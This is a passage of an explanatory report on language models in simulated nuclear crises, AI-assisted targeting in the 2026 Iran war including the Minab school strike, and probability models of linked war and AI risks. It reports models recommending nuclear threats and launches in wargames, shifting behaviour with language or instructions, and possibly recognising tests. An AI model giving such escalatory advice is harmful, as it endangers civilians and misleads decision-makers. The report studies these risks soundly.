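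The briefings also discouraged concessions. In the scenario about allies, for example, the models were told that looking weak would make partners defect. The lack of concessions may therefore reflect an accurate reading of the game. To test whether the models would ever recommend a concession, researchers would need a game in which compromise could benefit both sides.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

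Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, used short scenarios instead of a long game and collected far more answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest were about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

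In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use was recommended in less than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and never by Claude.

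A higher rate of recommended threats would matter only if leaders followed the advice. Suppose a president would make a nuclear threat only if a model recommended it, and would accept one in ten such recommendations. If the model recommended threats in 23 per cent of crises rather than 8 per cent, the president would make them in 2.3 per cent rather than 0.8 per cent. The benchmark measures only the recommendations. Experiments with people would be needed to test whether a president would accept one in ten, or nearly all of them because of automation bias.

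The models often changed their minds. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would agree with itself in all five runs only

0.85⁵ ≈ 44 per cent

of the time. But if every prompt were like that, at least four of the five runs would agree about 84 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. The models must therefore have been much less steady on some prompts than on others. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know which kind of answer he had received.

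A model that answers consistently may still give unsafe advice. Of the models tested, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

The models' choices depended heavily on which country they advised. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose nuclear options on average 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But an American officer who used a model to predict North Korea's next move could be misled if the model predicted nuclear threats mainly because of the country's reputation.

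Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear change for the other five models. GPT-5.2 moved in the same direction as in Payne's games with deadlines, but by much less.

Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. But the arms-control questions only let models cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on conditions. They picked it in only 12 of 64 answers in the escalation scenarios, so the listed options matched the models' preferred responses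 better there.

### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the question affects the answer. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each situation and language.

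When its side was already winning easily and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch 40 per cent of the time in English, but never in Japanese. In the same situation, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch 53 per cent of the time in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet's rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was about to lose, the language made little difference, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

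Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the question. With an English question, Claude Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese texts more often describe nuclear weapons in terms of the suffering they cause. The models almost never mentioned Hiroshima, but they brought up moral costs without being prompted. Even in English, Claude Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 answers that contained moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not.

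Switching to Japanese would not reliably prevent launches. Five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language. In the easily won contest, French lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent. A Claude model translated the prompts, which might have introduced small differences, but that would not explain the result with the English question.

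An apparently harmless instruction to write out all analysis in English had as large an effect as the change of language. It raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate in English from 40 per cent to 93 per cent. Armed forces that tested a model with one set of instructions and used it with another could get very different advice from what they saw in testing.

### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter accept that American officials will use language models and looked for simple ways to make the models less likely to escalate. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model from the French company Mistral. They chose it because it had little safety training, which should have made it hard to restrain. They tried adding short instructions to the prompt and changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

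Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28 per cent, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, the model took no nuclear actions in ten simulations, compared with about six in the ten ordinary ones.

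Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that some escalation is easy to remove, at least in one small model. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat could have scored well. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its rivals to go further. A useful adviser would have to tell when restraint calms an opponent and when it invites an attack, and escalation scores don't measure that ability.

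Users could also undo these measures. A commander who wanted bolder options could leave out the instruction to consider de-escalation. An organisation would be safer if it fixed such settings in advance and recorded any changes, so that one impatient leader could not alter them unnoticed.

### Model, training texts or game

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied too much between them to summarise in a single figure. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. In Payne's tournament, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games. In Touchent's study, it launched between 93 and 100 per cent of the time.

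Part of the gap comes from measuring nuclear use per game instead of per answer. A country with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games, the average length with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used them far more often than that in games with a deadline. Differences in rewards probably explain much of the rest of the gap. Touchent's models could win at once with no risk of retaliation, Payne's could gain territory by escalating, and the benchmark had no score to win.

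In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found the same pattern in a small wargame. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The study included only a few runs, so its findings are tentative.

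Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

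Both explanations could be true, since an order to win might bring out habits a model learned from such texts. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. If escalation disappeared without a goal, the training texts could not be the only cause.

That would be only partly reassuring, because real officers would seldom ask a model for advice without giving it an aim, and a president who wanted to win would probably say so. A model that escalates only when told to win could be dangerous in the crises where leaders are least willing to compromise.

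More detailed scenarios may produce milder results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of wars between the United States and its rivals, including one over Taiwan in 2030. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and their use mostly stayed limited. Exercises with people led him to similar conclusions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had already given the model lessons from wargames.

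### Models, leaders and newer systems

None of this shows how a human leader would behave. Panda and Reddie stress that games between language models provide data about language models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends using such experiments to explore how a mechanism might work, not to replace history or research with people. It also warns against treating a model's private notes as a clear view of its thinking. GPT-5.2's remark about certain defeat, for instance, may not be the reason for its choice.

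Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios, so nobody knows whether generals would have done better than the models. Schneider's human teams used nuclear weapons far less often than Payne's models, but they played a different game, with no live opponent to provoke them. League and Dawson note that human players also tend to act more readily in a game than in reality.

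Repeating a test many times does not solve this problem. A thousand runs of one model show very precisely how that model behaves, but they all share its biases, as League and Dawson point out. Likewise, a president who consulted five copies of one model would not be getting five independent opinions, even if their answers differed.

Touchent presented the decision to launch a nuclear strike as a move in an academic game because some models refused to answer when he asked about it directly. His launch rates leave out these refusals, which are also a kind of restraint. A model that treats a crisis as a game might behave differently if it treated the lives at stake as real, but this is hard to check with models that can recognise a test.

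By December 2026 the leading models were much more capable than any tested in these studies. Greater ability could make a model better at spotting a compromise or at finding a way to win, so the old results are a poor guide to how the new models would behave. The old results may stay relevant for longer inside armed forces, because classified networks often require software that runs on local computers, which can rule out the newest commercial models.

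Officers would also use a model with its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. A defence ministry would therefore have to test the exact system its staff use, in the languages they use, and repeat the tests after every update.

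## AI in the wars of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the United States relied on automated systems to an unprecedented degree. The war provides evidence that can't be obtained from simulations, because officers used these systems under real pressure and their mistakes killed people. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show how a government that had them would react to such an attack.

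### How Maven works

The main American system was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects of interest in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts without such tools spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the system in detail.

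Maven starts by combining data on a single map. In 2024 Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources, including satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications.

Suppose a drone flies over a missile launcher. A computer-vision model recognises the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven then compares the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher by distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. An officer chooses an option and can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards,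 Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list of targets, all within minutes.

Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, and lawyers and imagery specialists traditionally take part. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says it is unclear how much human oversight the AI-enabled steps received in Iran. The system's design may encourage automation bias, because an officer can accept a recommendation with a click but needs a reason to reject it.

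Maven also includes a language model. When the war began, this was Anthropic's Claude, the first leading model to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officers can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections or suggest courses of action. Klare writes that commanders use Maven and Claude together to generate the ranked lists, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Much of the public detail comes from Palantir's demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed features the company was still planning. None of these tasks involves advising a leader on whether to fight, so the war did not test the behaviour that researchers saw in simulated crises.

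Claude proved hard to replace. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, said that connecting a model to classified systems took a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on a few others. His remark supports the worry that armed forces will come to depend on software they can't quickly withdraw. The Pentagon also deepened its commitment to Maven early in the war. On 9 March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a permanent programme in the defence budget.

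### A thousand targets in a day

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare. The average after the first day was therefore about 325 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

Planners prepared the target list before the war, and some of the files were years old, so the first day's figure does not mean that AI found a thousand new targets in a day. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready to use. Maven's contribution is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same war without it.

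A series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 comes closer to a comparison. A targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the exercises had no real enemy, and other military technology had also improved since 2003.

The fast start did not bring a quick victory. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. When O'Connor wrote in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

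If Feldstein is right, AI could make war more likely by making a quick win look easy. But leaders can make this mistake without AI, as Putin did in Ukraine in 2022.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials have told several news organisations that American missiles hit the school. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

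The error began long before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a tool not linked to the official database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. Targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

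The outdated entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with officials involved in the inquiry, reports that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalise the targets. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars. The article also reports that some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

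Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the site, though such reviews had become routine in recent years without being compulsory. The officials could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and has caught some anomalies. The change suggests better software might have prevented the strike, but it is not evidence that the existing software caused it.

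CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored to save time. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven. Engineers can add a missing warning, but another one may not help if staff already ignore the ones they get.

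Nobody has established that AI contributed to the Minab strike. The wrong classification was a human error, and no public evidence shows that an algorithm misidentified the building. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew the same conclusion from its sources. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg for the September account in the Los Angeles Times also blamed the old intelligence, but listed overreliance on Maven among the causes. To confirm that overreliance contributed, investigators would have to show that officers would have checked the site more carefully if they had trusted the software less.

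In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

Speed can multiply such mistakes even if the software makes none of its own. If 2 per cent of the entries in a target database were out of date and reviewers caught nine out of ten, an attack on 1,000 targets would include two mistaken strikes on average. If the reviewers were so rushed that they caught only half, it would include ten. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error by copying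 existing procedures.

Humans were in the loop at several stages of the Minab strike, but they did not prevent the mistake. The same could happen with a false missile warning if each officer assumed that someone else, or the software, had checked it. Nuclear warning centres have an advantage because they can compare live data from satellites and radars, whereas the planners of the Minab strike seem to have relied on an old file.

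### The killing of Iran's leaders

The opening attack also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of his senior advisers. The CIA had identified a gathering of Iranian leaders, and Israel carried out the strike, according to the law and policy website Just Security. O'Connor includes Khamenei among the targets Maven helped hit, but it is not publicly known whether AI helped find him.

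The killings continued after the first day, and the dead included Ali Larijani, the senior Iranian official who was then negotiating indirectly with Washington, according to the legal website Lawfare. Israel's defence minister announced what Lawfare describes as a standing programme for killing leaders that replaced case-by-case decisions by the head of government.

Iran's system of government survived, and Khamenei's son succeeded him. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) argues that the United States promises to end Kim Jong Un's regime if he uses nuclear weapons, but could not end Iran's even with excellent intelligence about where the leaders were. It adds that the United States will probably never have intelligence that good about North Korea.

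A nuclear-armed leader might still fear for his own life. One response is to spread his weapons across more places and types of launcher, and another is to let subordinates fire them if he dies. Suppose that an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of killing the leader before he can order retaliation. If nobody else can give the order, the chance of retaliation is only 20 per cent. If his commanders would launch in three out of four cases where he had been killed, it rises to

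0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent.

North Korea has made this option explicit. Its revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) links delegation to dispersal, since mobile launchers in remote areas may lose contact with the leadership. It adds that delegation conflicts with Kim's desire for absolute control, and that nobody knows whether he would give up the authority.

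The Iran war and Khamenei's death may have strengthened Kim's reasons for delegation, but they probably did not create them. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call", according to The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*. But 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the clause probably just makes older plans public, because North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation already took a similar approach. The published text also seems to combine amendments from March 2026 with earlier ones, so North Korea may have adopted the clause before the war.

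The American campaign also suggests how delegating launch authority could go wrong. In 38 days the United States struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran. A similar campaign against North Korea could cut Kim off from his missile units within hours. A commander with authority to launch might take the silence as proof that Kim was dead, even if the Americans were only trying to disrupt the conventional army. Faster targeting would make this mistake more likely, because the North Koreans would have less time to restore one link before losing the next.

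A leader who expected to die in the first attack might plan to use nuclear weapons earlier. The Iran war can't show how strong that temptation would be, because Khamenei had no nuclear weapons. Another leader might conclude that Khamenei died because he had none, and feel safer with his own.

### AI in nuclear command and control

The Pentagon is adopting AI faster in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work than in its nuclear forces. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat". Some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. This fits Kristensen and Korda's working assumption that AI is used mainly for supporting tasks in nuclear command.

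Daniel Boguslaw's New Republic article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the greater danger comes before a launch. American officers use the term "left of launch" for ways of stopping a missile before it takes off, including cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. The term goes back at least to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. Boguslaw thinks AI is entering both the systems that predict a nuclear launch and those for attacking the launchers first. He fears that the apparent success of AI-supported intelligence in Iran will tempt commanders to use it against nuclear forces.

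These views are compatible. An intelligence agency might run a program that looks for signs of an imminent launch. Even if the program had no formal role in nuclear command, a president could decide to attack because of its prediction.

A prediction is also harder to check than an ordinary missile warning. After a launch, officers can check the satellite data against ground radars. But if software predicts that an enemy will launch tomorrow, a president can't be sure without waiting to see whether it happens. If the president attacks first, we may never learn whether the prediction was right.

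Boguslaw relies on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of what the armed forces want than of what their systems can do. The campaign in Iran is also weak evidence that AI could find Chinese or Russian missiles. American forces struck some 1,500 air-defence targets in Iran, which made it easier for drones and aircraft to search the country. They could not count on disabling Chinese or Russian air defences in the same way.

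### Reported changes to US nuclear guidance

NBC News reported on 5 August that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, was drafting a classified nuclear strategy that emphasised shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia (Carnegie Endowment, *Proliferation News*, 2026). Hours later Colby said he had no change of policy to announce and that the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy would not be made public (Breaking Defense, 2026).

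Colby also reportedly wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains as a requirement to be able to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear forces as possible in a massive nuclear attack. It accepts that dropping the requirement could reduce certain risks. This might ease China's fear that AI will help the United States find Chinese mobile missiles, which it would have to do in a first strike. But Chinese leaders could not read the secret guidance, and the American missiles would still exist.

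Supporters of tactical weapons argue that an enemy might not believe the threat of a huge strike, because a president might refuse to carry it out. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby wants limited options that a president could rationally use. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, said having more of these weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own.

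Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, the two senators who asked for a briefing on the review, disagree with Colby about whether making a strike easier to order would mainly deter the enemy or tempt the president. In the same letter, they argued that weapons that leaders see as more "usable" make a catastrophic nuclear war more likely, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*.

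Colby and Correll said the public policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons would stay the same. That policy already allows first use in extreme circumstances. By law, the administration must send Congress a summary of any changes to the president's guidance 60 days before they take effect. Markey and Merkley asked for answers to their questions by 15 December, according to Defense Daily.

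A greater role for tactical nuclear weapons could also bring AI into nuclear planning. Liang notes that some American analysts want to use such weapons against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Planners would then need to know the current positions of ships and troops, and Maven already finds moving targets for conventional strikes. A president could keep sole control of the launch order and still choose from targets that software had found and ranked.

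## Probability models and forecasts of linked risks

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing these dangers would want to know how likely they are. Researchers either calculate the probabilities from assumptions about each step or ask skilled people to estimate them. With either method, the answer depends partly on how the dangers are connected.

### Rivalry as a shared cause

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance of high rivalry between the great powers over the next few decades. If rivalry is high, a great-power war has a 20 per cent chance and an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance. Otherwise, each has a 2 per cent chance. At any given level of rivalry, neither event affects the other.

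The overall chance of war is then

0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4 per cent,

and the overall chance of an AI catastrophe is

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4 per cent.

Someone who knew only these totals might multiply them and conclude that both would happen in 0.33 per cent of possible futures. The correct figure is

0.3 × 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.63 per cent.

This is nearly twice as high, because both dangers occur mostly in the same hostile futures. For the same reason, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.2 per cent, slightly lower than the 11.5 per cent it would be if the two were independent.

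Without high rivalry, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 4.0 per cent. An analyst who studied only war would see that ending the rivalry cut the risk of war by 5.4 percentage points, but would miss the effect on AI risk. These benefits depend on rivalry being the cause of the dangers. If something deeper, such as a territorial dispute, caused both the rivalry and the dangers, friendlier relations might reduce the risks much less.

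In this example, news of an AI catastrophe should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of war from 7.4 to 14 per cent, because the catastrophe is evidence that rivalry is high, even though it does not cause war.

### Direct causes and a shared leader

If war also causes an AI catastrophe in a tenth of the wars that would otherwise have had none, the chance of both rises to 1.3 per cent. The chance of at least one stays the same, because every additional AI catastrophe follows a war that would have happened anyway. If AI errors instead start wars in 1 per cent of futures, all of which would otherwise have been free of catastrophe, the chance of at least one rises to 12.2 per cent.

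A shared leader can raise the chance of both catastrophes happening without changing the overall chance of each one. Suppose that when rivalry is high, one person, equally likely to be reckless or cautious, decides about both nuclear weapons and dangerous AI. The chance of war is 35 per cent under a reckless leader and 5 per cent under a cautious one, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 18 and 2 per cent. These figures average out to the original 20 and 10 per cent, but the chance of both catastrophes rises to 1.0 per cent, about three times what independence would imply.

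| Assumption | War | AI catastrophe | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 7.4% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Shared rivalry | 7.4% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 11.2% |
| Shared rivalry and shared leader | 7.4% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| Shared rivalry, and war can cause an AI catastrophe | 7.4% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| Shared rivalry, and AI errors can start wars | 8.4% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 12.2% |

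When rivalry is high, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 47 per cent under the reckless leader and 7 per cent under the cautious one. The real difference is probably smaller, because company executives and lower-level officials make many decisions about AI.

Double counting is easy in the last case. If an AI specialist also counts the wars that AI errors start, the figure for AI rises to 5.4 per cent. Adding the 8.4 per cent for war gives 13.8 per cent, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 12.2 per cent. Most of the excess comes from counting the same wars under both AI and war. The rest comes from futures with two separate catastrophes, which it makes sense to count twice when estimating the expected number of catastrophes but not the chance of at least one.

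Adding rivalry to the list as a third danger would also be a mistake. In the original example, rivalry accounts for about 7 percentage points of risk, but the figures for war and AI already include all of them.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

Engineers often analyse accidents with a fault tree. They put the accident, such as a reactor meltdown, at the top and work down through the events that could lead to it. An OR gate means any one of several events is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must happen. For rare events, the probabilities under an OR gate roughly add. Under an AND gate they multiply, provided the events are independent.

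Suppose a country would launch its missiles only if satellites and radar both reported an attack, and each gives a false report on 1 per cent of the nights in a crisis. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong on the same night only 0.01 per cent of the time. But suppose that a tenth of each system's errors come from something that affects both, such as a fault in shared software. The chance that both are wrong is then

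0.1 × 1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.11 per cent,

or about eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for example, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

AI could create common causes of failure by putting the same software in many places. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If one model interpreted the satellite images, checked the radar and briefed the president, agreement between the images, the radar and the briefing would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

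Sienicki and Sienicki also reject using a single formula, which multiplies an AI's capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of danger. People can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy, for example, so a low autonomy score should not make every risk estimate low.

### A model of nuclear war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They call such a war inadvertent, though it would be accidental in SIPRI's terms.

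In the American warning procedure, an alarm from one kind of sensor reaches a second stage only if another kind confirms it. The data that Barrett and colleagues used include 999 first-stage alarms between 1977 and 1983, but only six that reached the second stage.

The yearly rate of mistaken launches is

x₁·p₁ + x₂·p₂ + …,

where each x is the number of false alarms of one kind per year and each p is the chance that such an alarm passes every check and leads to a launch. The plus signs correspond to OR gates. Each p is a product of probabilities under an AND gate, such as the chance that officers take the alarm to the president and the chance that the president then orders a launch.

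A crisis between the two countries affects several parts of the tree. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times both satellites and radar must report an attack before leaders would consider launching, but that either is enough in a crisis. Their most likely value for the chance of a crisis is 2 per cent a year, which counts the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years, and they assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Under these assumptions, the two countries are in a crisis for an average of about 14 hours a year, but those hours account for roughly half of the risk.

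The average estimate of the risk is 2 per cent a year and the median is 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how often a president would launch after a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjust for the alarms that did not lead to a launch. After *n* such alarms, this method gives an average estimate of

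1 / (n + 2).

That is 33 per cent after one alarm and 8 per cent after ten, which may be far too high for a decision to start a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model leaves out many other ways for the system to fail. A risk of 2 per cent a year would still leave a 47 per cent chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a war, so the fact that none occurred does not settle whether the estimates are too high.

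The model does not include AI, but its treatment of time applies to AI quite directly. If leaders have *w* minutes to decide and officers need *y* minutes on average to identify a false alarm, the chance that they fail to do so in time is

e^(−w/y).

If officers had ten minutes to decide and took an average of two minutes to check an alarm, they would fail to resolve 0.7 per cent of false alarms in time. If faster weapons left only five minutes, they would fail to resolve 8 per cent. If AI then halved the average checking time, the figure would return to 0.7 per cent. Faster analysis therefore makes leaders safer only if it cuts checking time by a larger proportion than faster weapons cut decision time.

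In the model, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, or to 0.5 per cent if each instead lowered its alert level half of the time. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the yearly totals, since an error in the overall rate of false alarms would affect the estimates for both remedies.

A reckless leader might both provoke more crises and be quicker to launch during them. Barrett and colleagues treat the chance of a crisis as independent of leaders' decisions, so their model leaves out the possibility that one person could raise the risk in both ways.

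### Clare's model of great-power war

Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), published a broader model in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He estimated the chance that great-power war would lead to an existential catastrophe before 2100. He put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers at about 35 per cent, and of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent.

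The model has several pathways. In one, smoke from a nuclear war cools the climate severely, an effect known as nuclear winter. Clare guessed that a large nuclear exchange would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing one. In another, the winner sets up a worldwide totalitarian regime that can never be removed. He put the chance of such a regime arising after a war at 1 per cent, and the chance that it would then be permanent at 1 per cent, which gives a combined chance of one in 10,000. He thought the chance that a second disaster destroys a weakened civilisation was about the same.

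Clare thought that great powers were more likely than not to develop enormously powerful new weapons. He estimated the chance of their use at 5 to 30 per cent without a great-power war and 30 to 70 per cent with one. He put the chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1 to 15 per cent without a war and 0.5 to 25 per cent with one. He put the total risk at 1 to 2 per cent by 2100, with more than 99 per cent of it coming from future weapons.

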